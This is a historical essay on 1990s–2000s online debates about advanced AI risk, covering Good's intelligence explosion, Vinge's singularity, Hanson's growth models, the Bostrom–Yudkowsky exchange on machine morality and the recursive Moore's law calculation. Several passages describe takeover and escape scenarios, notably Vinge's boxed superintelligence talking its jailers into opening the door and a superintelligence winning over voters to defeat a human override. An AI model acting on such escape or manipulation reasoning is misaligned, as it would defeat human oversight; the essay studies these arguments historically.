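# Early online debates about advanced AI risk, and the divide between economic and safety perspectives

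## The ideas and terms both sides started from

From the early 1990s onward, people who expected machines to become more intelligent than humans argued about what would follow, first on mailing lists and later on blogs, years before universities, companies or governments paid the question much attention. The disagreement that runs through most of the record began in 1998 between Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist of artificial intelligence (AI). They disputed whether advanced AI would speed up the whole economy, as farming and industry had, or come as a sudden jump by a single system.

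The two men came to represent two ways of thinking about the subject. People who take the economic perspective treat advanced AI as one more technology in a growing economy, and reason from growth rates, competition, trade and law. For instance, Hanson (1998) asked in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* how the supply and demand of investment capital would have to change before world growth could speed up sharply. People who take the safety perspective treat advanced AI as an agent, meaning something that acts in pursuit of goals. Those goals may conflict with ours, so they ask whether people could keep control of it. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation that Yudkowsky helped to found, attributed the danger to indifference rather than malice, because people need scarce resources to survive and an AI could have other uses for those resources.

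Both perspectives cut across professions. In *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) framed the safety side's central question as one about returns on investment. Other safety researchers work with growth models, and some economists fear human extinction. The economic perspective is not always reassuring, either. In one of Hanson's models, wages can fall below what a human needs to live on.

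### Good's intelligence explosion

The safety perspective starts from an argument by I. J. Good, a British statistician. In December 1958 he lectured at IBM, mostly about perceptrons, an early kind of artificial neural network. On the last page of the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he reasoned that once somebody had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design a better one. Machines would then take over the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. The result could be Utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. He also thought the change would come quickly. No mechanical brain would be of much use until it was near a "critical size", and soon after that there would be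 a great many excellent ones.

Some of these ideas predate the online debates. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) begins with the novelist Samuel Butler, who warned in 1863 that machines would come to dominate mankind. The mathematician John von Neumann said in 1949 that automata above a certain complexity could build automata more complex than themselves, and Alan Turing expected in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control.

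Later writers usually quoted the version in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine, now usually called a superintelligence, as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and its successor could do better still. This loop, which later writers called recursive self-improvement, would produce an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. People would never have to invent anything again after the first such machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control," a condition from which most of the safety perspective grew.

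Good also considered whether an ultraintelligent machine would be worth its cost. The engineer B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of only average human intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that anyone able to build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He gave no calculation for the factor of two, though much of his argument depends on it. One estimate put the value of the economist John Maynard Keynes to the world at £100,000 million or more. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative.

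Good's dates were wrong. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he gave the date as 1978, and in 1965 he wrote that ultraintelligence was more likely than not within the twentieth century. His argument does not depend on a date, and its gaps matter more than these errors.

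Good's argument that a machine could design a better machine leaves open how much better the new machine would be, and how soon it would arrive. Suppose the first redesign takes a year. If each later redesign takes half as long as the one before, all of them will be finished within two years. If each takes twice as long, because the easy improvements went first, ten redesigns take 1,023 years. Machines improve machines in both cases, but only the first is an explosion. In a note of 1962, Good used "explosive" to mean far faster than any science had ever developed before, which is too vague to calculate with. He allowed in the same essay that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he bet against it, and an editor of the volume added that some problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time. When Yudkowsky returned to the question in 2013, he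 called it "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking ability a system gains when it uses its thinking ability to improve itself.

Good also never settled how many machines there would be. The lecture ends with a great many of them, but in 1962 he preferred a single one controlled by the United Nations, because he feared that several would come into conflict. Hanson and Yudkowsky would later spend much of their time on whether there would be one or many.

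Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) show how the safety side later built on Good's work. They set out to defend three claims: there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100; there is then a good chance that an intelligence explosion would produce vastly superhuman AI; and an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. An economist can accept the first claim and doubt the second, as happened in much of the later argument.

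### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up Good's idea at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large computer networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He was confident largely because computer hardware had been improving steadily.

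Vernor Vinge called the event a singularity because he thought it would force people to discard their models of the world. His best analogy was to evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, but humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would surpass us roughly as much as we surpass other animals.

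Vinge complained that Good had not followed the idea to its most disturbing consequences. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought nobody could prevent such machines from being built, because each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban merely ensures that somebody else gets there first. Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, had proposed confining the machines with physical barriers or rules so that people could examine their results safely. Vinge doubted that either would work. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the jailers would be nearly two years for the prisoner, who would eventually think of "helpful advice" that also led them to open the door. Rules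 strict enough to be safe, he argued, would make the machine less capable, and competition would favour versions without them.

Much of this is economics. Vinge's case against bans, and half of his case against confinement, rests on competition between the people who build the machines. He made this argument in a few sentences, without asking how large the advantage would be or whether several competitors might restrain one another.

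He was less certain than his opening lines suggest. He wrote that if single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1993 might be as much as ten billion times less powerful than the brain. In that case, hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s and the runaway would never begin. He also separated "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He suggested that a dog's mind, even at enormous speed, might never reach a human insight. An economist can model weak superhumanity as a large supply of fast, cheap labour, but strong superhumanity is much harder to model.

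The word "singularity" soon had more than one meaning. Vinge used it for the arrival of superhuman minds, after which we cannot predict the future. Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) used it for a sharp break in the trend of economic growth, and counted farming and industry as earlier cases. People who meant one of these often ended up answering people who meant the other.

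### Growth, returns and replacement

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity, such as the world's yearly output, increases in a year. The debaters usually preferred the doubling time, the number of years the quantity takes to double at its current rate. If output grows by a fraction g each year, then after T years it has multiplied by (1 + g) to the power T. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for T gives

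T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 4% a year, T is 0.693 / 0.0392, or about 17.7 years. At 40% a year it is 0.693 / 0.336, or about 2.1 years. The gap looks modest until one lets it run: after twenty years the economy growing at 4% is a little over twice its old size, and the one growing at 40% is more than 800 times its old size. For comparison, Hanson puts the doubling time at about a quarter of a million years when people lived by foraging, about a thousand years under farming and about fifteen years now, as he summarises it in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*.

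Diminishing returns means that each further unit of an input adds less than the unit before. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, used a standard formula in which output depends on technology (A), labour (L), ordinary computers (M) and all other capital, such as factories and training (K). With his example numbers it reads

Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

Doubling computers alone raises output by about 1.4%, while doubling labour, computers and other capital together raises it by about 71%.

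The answer to the same question is less clear for ideas. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson described two opposing forces. Innovators use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, but a larger economy can explore more ideas, which speeds growth up. This uncertainty is similar to the gap in Good's argument, but it concerns a whole economy rather than a single machine.

The last notion is the difference between a machine that complements a worker, making his contribution more valuable, and one that replaces him by doing his job. Hanson's example is the horse, which carriages made more useful and cars later made unnecessary. Keynes used the term "technological unemployment" for what happens when people find ways to economise on labour faster than they find new uses for it (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). Vinge expected it to occur as the singularity approached.

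In Hanson's model, growth and wages change sharply once machines can replace human workers cheaply. At first, machines able to do a person's whole job cost too much to build, so all labour is human. The labour supply grows only as fast as the population, at 1.5% a year in his example, and wages rise with output per person. Once such machines become cheap enough, investors can add workers as fast as is profitable. Growth rises from 4.3% a year, a doubling in 16 years, to 45%, a doubling in 18 months. (These rates compound continuously, so 45% comes to about 57% over a full year.) Wages then fall along with the price of computers, which halves every two years in the example. If customers keep paying for some services because a human performs them, the doubling time is 27 months instead, and human wages can keep rising.

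Hanson called his choices conservative, and in one respect they were, since he let technology improve at a fixed pace and left out any feedback from growth to invention. But he also assumed that new capital, including machine workers, is available as soon as someone pays for it and never wears out, both of which raise growth. His figures are more useful for showing how replacing human workers with machines can affect a growth model than as a forecast.

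The machines in this model are either property or independent workers that use their wages to repay the cost of making them. The model does not include a machine with goals of its own, like Vinge's prisoner. Someone on the economic side would say that this leaves out a remote complication in order to get an answer, while someone on the safety side would say that such a machine is the main thing to study.

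### Mailing lists, group blogs and voting forums

People had these arguments in three kinds of place, each of which favoured different voices. On a mailing list, every message goes by email to every subscriber, and any subscriber can answer. A newcomer's post looks just like a professor's, and whoever writes often and quickly dominates the discussion. When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed Vinge's concept on the Extropians list, a selection of fifteen posts had eight writers, with Hanson writing four and Vinge two. The drawback is that outsiders may never see the discussions, which the list's early subscribers agreed to keep private.

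In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared group blog, Overcoming Bias, about "foom", their word for a sudden takeoff by one system that leaves the rest of the world behind. On a group blog, a few regular authors choose the subjects and write at length, while everyone else comments underneath. This format suits a long argument between two people better than it suits a third person with a good objection.

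On a voting forum such as LessWrong, any member can post, and readers' votes help decide what others see. Voting sorts a large volume of writing, but it does so by the opinions of existing members, so a critic has to win them over before many of them will read him. Muehlhauser posted his timeline there, and a reader objected that he had cherry-picked by leaving out all the clever people who doubted the whole idea. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised it before 1993. Someone replied that nobody bothers to criticise an idea until it becomes popular. That is probably right, and it makes it hard to tell from the early record how many people had heard the argument and not believed it.

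## The Extropians mailing list, 1991 to 2000

Hanson and Yudkowsky first argued on the mailing list of the Extropy Institute, a small Californian non-profit. Its president was Max More, an Englishman who had studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. The Observer (1995) reported that while there he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American firm that freezes people after death in the hope that they can be revived later. He then went to Los Angeles for a doctorate and met Tom Morrow. Together they worked out a philosophy of "extropy", their word for the opposite of entropy. They founded the institute in 1990 with the futurist FM-2030, according to *The Subculture*, a book chapter about the group. More later recalled in the newsletter of Roots of Progress that it began with two graduate students and no money.

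Perry Metzger, a computer security specialist, started the mailing list and very soon turned it over to others, as More (1996) told subscribers. When the list's origins came up again, More (2001) pointed to the 1991 entry in the institute's own history.

### Outlook and rules

The Ottawa Citizen (1995) described the Extropians as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians. The list's welcome message, reposted by its manager David McFadzean (1996), described members as sharing an interest in overcoming human limits through science, technology and reason. Their topics included longer lives, artificial intelligence, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), space colonies and "the economics of accelerating change". Many called themselves libertarians, and one of the five Extropian principles was "Dynamic Optimism". The message listed artificial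 intelligence among the things to look forward to and had no entry for its dangers.

The message also told newcomers that the list was for new ideas, and that anyone who came to defend socialised medicine or a natural death at sixty could expect other members to refute and then ignore him. The list had a private legal code for disputes, with the administrator as judge and an adjudicator for appeals. The code was in keeping with the recommended reading, which included David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, a case for private law and no government.

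An economist who reasoned from markets and private contracts fit in easily on the list, but a member who wanted governments to slow AI down would have had a harder time, because most of the others would have considered the basic questions already settled against him.

These rules did not keep the list peaceful. Tim May (1996), who had moved to the Cypherpunks list on cryptography and privacy, recalled that for most of 1993 the Extropians wrote more each day than the Cypherpunks did. Members complained of noise. The managers tried ratings for posters and quotas on posts, which May thought were worse than the noise, and by early 1994 he and Metzger had both left. James Wilson (1994) forwarded list statistics to the Cypherpunks showing only 24 messages, from 21 people, in about a week at the end of May 1994. By 1998 the list was lively again, and a single thread could draw several long replies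 in a day.

### Archives and members

The list was private for its first five years. Subscribers had to ask a post's writer before forwarding it to an outsider, as Tim Freeman (1996) explained. One purpose of this rule was to let people speak without their employers finding out. More agreed that an anonymous email account protected them better, and gave this as one reason for dropping the rule. The public archive began in July 1996, a couple of weeks before More (1996) announced it. Some later accounts wrongly say that everything before 1998 is private.

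More had almost all of the early posts, mostly on floppy disks. Hanson, who had many megabytes of his own, proposed that a volunteer collect everyone's copies and permissions, then run a program to delete every post and quotation from people who had not agreed. More (1996) seconded the idea and was still asking for a volunteer later that month, but the collection was never published. The unpublished posts include those from 1993, the list's busiest early year and the year of Vinge's paper, so hardly anyone outside the list can know whether a subscriber argued then that superintelligence would be dangerous.

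Widely circulated lists of famous Extropians are not very reliable. More has credited "Hal Finney and several other extropians" with creating Bitcoin, but its inventor used a pseudonym and nobody has proved who it was. The posts themselves are better evidence. In August 1996 Hanson and Finney were discussing what to do with their old messages, so both were early members. Hanson brought economics to the discussions. Finney, a programmer who had worked on the encryption software PGP, wrote part of the welcome message and was good at asking simple questions that nobody else had asked. Yudkowsky, who was nineteen in December 1998, had plans for building an AI and was very confident in them.

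According to CryptoCoinsNews, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, both known for early designs of digital money, made expert contributions to the list's technical discussions of cryptography. Later accounts usually also mention Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist who went on to study whole brain emulation (running a copy of a particular brain on a computer) with Nick Bostrom. The evidence that Eric Drexler posted is weaker. The welcome message recommended two of his books, which shows only that members read him.

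Bostrom was a philosopher at the London School of Economics. His early papers were mostly about what technology would make possible. *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997) proposed a new kind of philosophy aimed at prediction, and *What is Transhumanism?* (1998) attacked the assumption that the human condition stays the same. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) discussed when superintelligence might arrive.

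In August 1998 Bostrom sent the list an entry on superintelligence for an FAQ. Bostrom (1998) defined it much as Good had, but expressly included social skills. He expected the hardware to come from faster processors and the software from neuroscience, perhaps through a neural network that would learn from experience as a child does. He then asked what people could do to make its arrival benefit humans rather than harm them. He thought this might be the most important task humanity would ever face, and too broad for computer scientists alone. He wanted economists, philosophers, military strategists and legislators to work on it as well.

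### The exchange on morality, December 1998

On 2 December, Yudkowsky (1998) told a subscriber, Paul Hughes, that he did not trust the goals built into humans because they served evolution's purposes rather than ours. He wanted a goal that followed from pure logic, and thought he had found one.

He assumed that moral questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion, and that nobody yet knows them. He reasoned that a superintelligence could discover these answers and would act on them, so the right thing to do was to create one, whatever the answers turned out to be.

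Yudkowsky defended the first assumption with something like a wager. If moral questions have no real answers, then nothing he does is truly wrong, and he loses nothing by acting as though the answers exist. Alejandro Dubrovsky, another subscriber, objected that moral answers might vary from one observer to another and still bind Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky conceded the point and changed his wording, but he thought such a morality was less plausible and did not see it as a strong argument against the singularity.

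Finney asked how anyone could pick out the "absolute" morality from the infinite number of possible rules for ranking actions, and whether such a morality really existed. Yudkowsky answered that he did not know. He compared the problem to telling true beliefs about the world from false ones, which he could not solve either, and hoped that a superintelligence would solve both.

Bostrom (1998) entered the thread on 4 December, under the subject line "Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?", and attacked the second assumption. He wrote that people may lack a complete and certain account of morality, but they do know some of it, for instance that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. If they also know that it would be good for the people now alive to survive, speed is no longer all that counts. He felt pretty sure that waiting would be right if postponing the singularity by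 one year would greatly improve everyone's chances of living through it.

Yudkowsky replied about three hours later. He put the probability that such torture is "not right" at 90% or more and said he would cheerfully shoot the torturer, but he would not call this knowledge. His main answer was that human survival needed no special protection. Yudkowsky (1998) argued that if human survival really is the moral thing, superintelligences will be bound by the same reasoning as we are, and that if the reasoning is mistaken, they will not be. He acknowledged that if they turned out not to be bound by morality at all, "we have a REAL problem", and he knew of no way to find out without trying.

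He also rejected the year's delay. About 150,000 people die every day, he pointed out, and the longer the singularity took, the likelier humanity was to wipe itself out first. Neither man added up the daily deaths, but over a year they come to about 55 million, a little under 1% of the people then alive. If the singularity would save everyone who lived to see it, a year's wait would make up for those deaths by raising everyone else's chance of survival by about one part in a hundred, which is a small improvement to expect from a year of precautions.

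The second drawback is the important one, and Yudkowsky never quantified it. He had explained to Hughes that as technology improves, it takes fewer resources either to reach the singularity or to destroy the world, until one person with nanotechnology could do either. A group that tried to hold everyone else back would, he argued, need so many researchers that one of them would cheat. Vinge had made the same argument against bans, also with little attempt to measure anything.

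Bostrom's next message survives in long quotations in Yudkowsky's reply of 6 December. In the passage for which the exchange is remembered, Bostrom wrote that he was not at all certain a superintelligent being had to be moral. Some very intelligent humans are very wicked, he argued, and he saw no threshold of intelligence above which wickedness becomes impossible. A superintelligence should be able to recognise what is good, but whether it would be motivated to act accordingly "is a different question." He concluded that its makers should build in strong moral drives and tie them to a morality that places great value on human survival. He later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

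Yudkowsky (1998) called the proposal "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what would happen if the builders got the values wrong or if two of the values conflicted, and he asked Bostrom to define "human". An AI with too rigid a definition might keep people alive forever while forbidding them to upload (move their minds into computers) or even relieve their own boredom, and he said he would prefer a quick death. He argued that any error in the initial values would either cancel out or amplify as the AI developed, and that nobody could say where an amplified error would lead. The makers should therefore program the AI to look for correct answers rather than give it a particular set. He gave this kind of coercion a 1% chance of producing a paradise where the alternative was extermination. He also wrote that making sure the machines would be kind to humans would be immoral, as bad as torturing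 children to death.

On 7 December Bostrom (1998) restated his plan. People should first define a moral system that places great value on their own survival and on their gradual change into something more than human, then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. The machine would be intelligent enough to work out how they meant the system to apply, so it need not get stuck on a bad definition. He also suggested, as a safeguard, a clause letting humans or their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic decision. He admitted that if the builders still got it wrong, everyone might be finished.

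Yudkowsky had compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop. Bostrom wanted to climb aboard while it was still moving slowly and get into the driver's seat. He said people should favour human survival even if doing so were slightly immoral, because they want to live and the universe has enough room for them.

Yudkowsky's argument fails if a mind can know what is good and not care, and he gave no reason to think this impossible. But Bostrom's answer to the problem of definitions works only if the machine already wants to follow what people meant. Making it want this was his second step, and he had no method for it. His democratic clause has a similar weakness, since a superintelligence with superhuman social skills could presumably win over the voters. When Yudkowsky pressed him to explain how anyone could control a superintelligence, Bostrom said he hoped to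 write a paper on it over the Christmas holiday. His *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2003, held that superintelligence "would not be just another technological development", which is close to a direct denial of the economic perspective.

### Other arguments about danger, and the singleton

Few of the subscribers who joined in sided with Bostrom. Hughes (1998) objected to Yudkowsky on more personal grounds. Yudkowsky had written that he would accept a superintelligence's judgement even if it meant human extinction, and that he gave 98% to the singularity being good but only 40% to human awareness. Hughes replied that he was surer of his own awareness than of any argument about the singularity, and preferred to keep it while he became more intelligent in his own way. A subscriber using the name Zenarchy (1998) thought that only churches, politicians and other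 powerful people had anything to fear, and that everyone else could now relax and meditate.

John Clark doubted that hardwired rules could make an AI safe, arguing that nobody can outsmart something vastly more intelligent than himself. Bostrom agreed that coercion was hopeless. On 8 December he proposed instead choosing the machine's values so that it would not want to hurt anyone: "If nobody wants to commit crimes, you don't need any police."

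In February 1999, Yudkowsky set objective morality aside for the sake of argument and claimed that he could write an AI that would run without any initial goals. Yudkowsky (1999) argued that goals were unnecessary, so simplicity was a reason to leave them out. He suspected that superintelligences would have no goal systems at all. Bostrom (1999) replied that intelligent behaviour means smart, purposeful action, which an AI without purposes could hardly produce. If an AI must have goals, someone or something has to decide what they are.

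The clearest warning in the surviving posts of those years is a short reply by Bostrom. In March 1999 a subscriber imagined an AI that improved itself so quickly that it went far beyond nanotechnology before anyone noticed. He could not see such a being caring about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom asked why not. He wrote that if the AI were even slightly better off with our atoms, we could all be dead, unless we had been wise enough to make it ethical. The Singularity Institute later described the same danger from an AI that is indifferent to people.

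Bostrom is also the writer most closely associated with the "singleton", a single power that makes all the top-level decisions. His later paper *The Future of Human Evolution* describes a world with only one independent power of this kind, such as a world government. The word was already in use on the list in 1998, and Yudkowsky brought it up in the December exchange. He wrote that if everyone's intelligence rose in perfect step, people would probably merge into a singleton indistinguishable from one produced by an AI. Bostrom answered that this could easily happen even if intelligence did not rise in perfect step.

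The idea is broader than Good's preference for a single machine, because it leaves open who or what is in charge and how it got there. Economics is also least useful in the situation it describes, because competition and trade need at least two parties. In a world with one decision-maker, everything depends on what that decision-maker wants. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both thought such a world likely enough to mention in passing, but neither argued for it in these messages. That September, in the list's discussion of Vinge and economic growth, Hanson had already challenged some of the assumptions behind a sudden singularity.

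### The Singularitarians

On 5 April 1999 Yudkowsky announced his own mailing list. Its members, the Singularitarians, were to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible". Yudkowsky (1999) admired the Extropians, who at their best threw off "sparkles of concentrated future shock", but he repeated three complaints about them. They said too little about what to do now, none of them had the resources to do it, and too many of their posts were poor. He would approve each new member himself, looking for people with time, brains, influence or money. He expected to relax the entry standards for any millionaire who might be interested, because brains were easier to find than money.

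Members could discuss business plans, publicity and technical projects. The charter excluded philosophy, ethics and morality, except for brief mentions, and the question "whether a future is desirable in principle." Members could return to the Extropians list to debate these topics. The group most eager to build a superintelligence had therefore excluded the question Bostrom had asked four months earlier, about what would happen if one did not care about morality.

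So there was not yet a safety camp. Bostrom had several of its main arguments, but he had no organisation behind him, and he too wanted superintelligence to arrive and hoped that people could grow into it. Yudkowsky was organising, but to make superintelligence arrive sooner. In September he asked the Extropians how their institute had started, who had paid for it and how it had found volunteers. *The Plan to Singularity*, which he wrote in 1999 and revised in 2000, proposed that he set up his own institution to reach that goal. This became the Singularity Institute in July 2000, and Yudkowsky turned it towards safety only after he changed his mind about what a superintelligence would want.

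## The first economic objection: Hanson and Yudkowsky in 1998

By 1998 Hanson thought that discussions of the singularity were too unfocused to test the idea, so he tried to get people to criticise a single version of it. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998) lists the 34 people he invited to comment. They included I. J. Good, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and two economists besides Hanson, Brad De Long and Hal Varian. Thirteen people sent comments, and Vinge answered them. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could then join the discussion on the Extropians list. Neither De Long nor Varian wrote any of the posts in the published selection, so Hanson supplied most of the economics.

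### Vinge's timing

Hanson's main question was how fast the change would be. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), he noted that most people would accept an unimaginable transformation over a billion years, whereas Vinge expected one within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Vinge had allowed that the change might be slower. Hanson thought this showed Vinge was reasonable, but it was not an argument for a fast transformation.

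Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up when the processors that do the thinking get faster. He objected that progress had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much effect on growth.

Finney replied that many things affect the rate of progress, and that computers might still do too little of the world's thinking to make a difference. If computer power kept doubling roughly every two years, as Moore's law predicts, computers would do most of that thinking within a few decades, and eventually millions of times as much as people do. If their methods were as good as ours, they might solve problems faster by a similar factor. Finney also suspected that economic growth was the wrong measure, because laboratories might produce ideas much faster than cautious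 people would adopt them.

Hanson answered that there had always been more ideas than anyone could use. He wrote that even if total computing power did drive growth, and kept growing at its current rate once it dominated the economy, the economy would double about every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge. This was a large concession, since it meant growth of about 40% a year.

Finney also thought people might be able to say something about life after the singularity. A butterfly doesn't understand people, but it avoids them because they are large animals, which is the fact about them that matters most to it. Humans might predict a few simple things about much greater minds in the same way, and he thought Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might be an example. Max More also objected to Vinge's timing. He expected a superintelligence to need money and the cooperation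 of people and firms, which would slow it to roughly their pace.

Vinge's answer reached the list on 16 September. He reduced his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and the progress that followed would be harder to understand than past advances. Neither claim concerns speed, and he considered a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no singularity all possible. He ranked a very hard takeoff from a finely distributed system first. His second-ranked outcome was that no singularity would occur because people would never learn to manage the complexity of software.

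Hanson gave up about half an hour after forwarding this message, writing "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge had a specific concept and an analysis behind it, but Vinge seemed to mean only that superhumans would bring big changes. In Hanson's view, Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast this would happen, but would not elaborate on them or defend them. This was a little unkind to Vinge, who had just answered thirteen critics, but Hanson was right that an economist had nothing left to test.

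### Income or raw power

Yudkowsky seemed to Hanson to be the only person there willing to defend "explosive growth", meaning sudden and very rapid growth of the world economy. On 17 September Hanson (1998) asked him which earlier processes he would accept as comparable, and suggested the evolution of the biosphere, the growth of cities, scientific progress, animal learning and several others. If Yudkowsky accepted none of them and was relying on theory alone, Hanson wanted him to state the theory concisely.

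Yudkowsky objected to the suggestion that he was alone, and named Drexler and the roboticist Hans Moravec as allies. He wrote that he did not "know or care about" very rapid world economic growth. He expected concrete events, such as the creation of a superintelligence with a billion times a human's raw power. He hypothesized that an intelligence about five times the human level would move very quickly to nanotechnology and then to billions of times human intelligence. He said that the valid reasons for believing this could be understood only with technical knowledge.

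Hanson (1998) replied the next day that he did not know what a multiple of human power meant, since machines were already that much faster than people at arithmetic. He argued that the important part of intelligence is the ability to solve real problems, and that the natural measure of this ability is the income such thinkers can command. If Yudkowsky rejected this measure, he would have to propose another. He would also have to say when all this would happen and how short a "short time" was. Hanson thought he had enough technical knowledge to follow any reasons Yudkowsky might offer. He had trained as a physicist and worked in the aerospace industry before his doctorate, according to IEEE Spectrum.

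Income has advantages as a measure, since it combines many different abilities and gives little weight to those that are useless or already cheap, like fast arithmetic. But it depends on scarcity as well as ability. In the growth model that Hanson announced twelve days later, machine workers' wages fall every year as their numbers grow, though their ability does not decline. Income also leaves out whatever a thinker gets by means other than trade, which later became the safety side's main worry. Yudkowsky raised neither objection in these posts and offered no measure of his own, so the two men still had no shared way to state their disagreement.

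That evening Yudkowsky posted a mock-biblical but fair history of the debate, in which each profession sees the singularity in its own image. The economist expects it to be rapid but knowable, "like all other revolutions", while Yudkowsky, who satirizes himself as the "cognitive engineer", exalts intelligence above all other things.

### Recursive Moore's law

Yudkowsky did have one calculation, which he and Hanson had already argued about briefly in November 1996. Hanson had written that smarter beings would not necessarily improve themselves faster, because getting smarter might become harder so quickly that each step took longer than the last. Yudkowsky (1996) replied that it did not matter how the difficulty grew. He argued that computer power doubles every two years, and that once computers do the research, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers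 experience them. Computer power would therefore go to infinity four years after the computers doing the research reached human equivalence. He called this "recursive Moore's law".

The first doubling takes two years. The researchers are themselves computers, so they now think twice as fast and do the next two years' work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

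2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Yudkowsky repeated the argument in his essay *Staring Into the Singularity*, where he expected computers to reach human equivalence around 2035 if they kept improving at the old rate.

In 1996 Hanson replied briefly that computer power is not the same as smartness and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for the two subjective years. Another subscriber, William Kitchen (1996), gave a reason to doubt that figure. Yudkowsky had assumed that the minds behind Moore's law stayed the same while the machines improved. Kitchen replied that engineers already used computers to lay out and simulate new ones, and that there were many more engineers than before, so the amount of thinking that went into each doubling had been increasing all along. He expected intelligent machines to produce a curve much like the existing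 one, perhaps with a shorter but still constant doubling time.

Hanson returned to the calculation on 18 September 1998, calling it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. He was not sure whose thinking was supposed to determine the doubling time. If it was all of humanity's, he wrote, the doubling time should have shortened as the population tripled after 1930, and if it was only that of hardware researchers, it should have shortened as their number grew over half a century. It had not shortened. He added that no one would expect it to halve if the number of researchers doubled the following year. He had no figures for the number of researchers and asked whether anyone else did.

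Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the calculation as an illustration of explosive growth, not a technical argument for it. He agreed that he could not justify continuing the doublings forever, or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He still thought the scenario was pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He argued that once technology can improve the minds that create it, the resulting positive feedback "vastly speeds things up". With as much computing power as a human brain and a Manhattan Project to help him, he said, he could have a transhuman intelligence running within five years, and the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

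Positive feedback alone does not produce an explosion. Whether one occurs depends on how much harder each step is than the one before, as with Good's machines. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky put a number on this, and the calculation that follows does not appear in their posts.

Suppose each doubling requires r times as much research effort as the last, and the researchers think twice as fast after each one. Each doubling then takes r/2 times as long as the one before, so the nth doubling takes

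2 × (r/2)^(n−1) years

If r is below 2, the doubling times shrink and add up to 4/(2 − r) years. Yudkowsky assumed that r is 1, which gives his four years. The total is eight years if r is 1.5 and forty if r is 1.9. If r is exactly 2, every doubling takes two years, as it always did. If r is above 2, progress slows down. At 2.5, for example, the tenth doubling takes about fifteen years.

Hanson's evidence bears on r, but it proves less than he seems to have thought. If the number of researchers grows while the doubling time stays the same, each doubling takes more effort than the last, so r is greater than 1. But r has to reach 2 to prevent the explosion. According to one old estimate, which Hanson cites in his paper on growth modes, the number of American engineers doubled every ten years. If the number of hardware researchers grew at that rate, it rose by about 15% during each two-year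 doubling of computer power. Then r is about 1.15, and computer power goes to infinity after 4.7 years instead of four.

Kitchen's point is a stronger objection. If half of the design effort depended on the power of the engineers' computers, the total effort would have grown faster than the number of engineers, and r would be about 1.6. The explosion fails only if that share was at least four-fifths, which seems high for the 1990s. These figures assume that doubling the speed of both the engineers and their computers would double their output. Damien Sullivan, who repeated Kitchen's argument in 1998, asked whether the next step would be explosive as opposed to exponential and wrote, "I don't see why," but on these numbers it could have been explosive.

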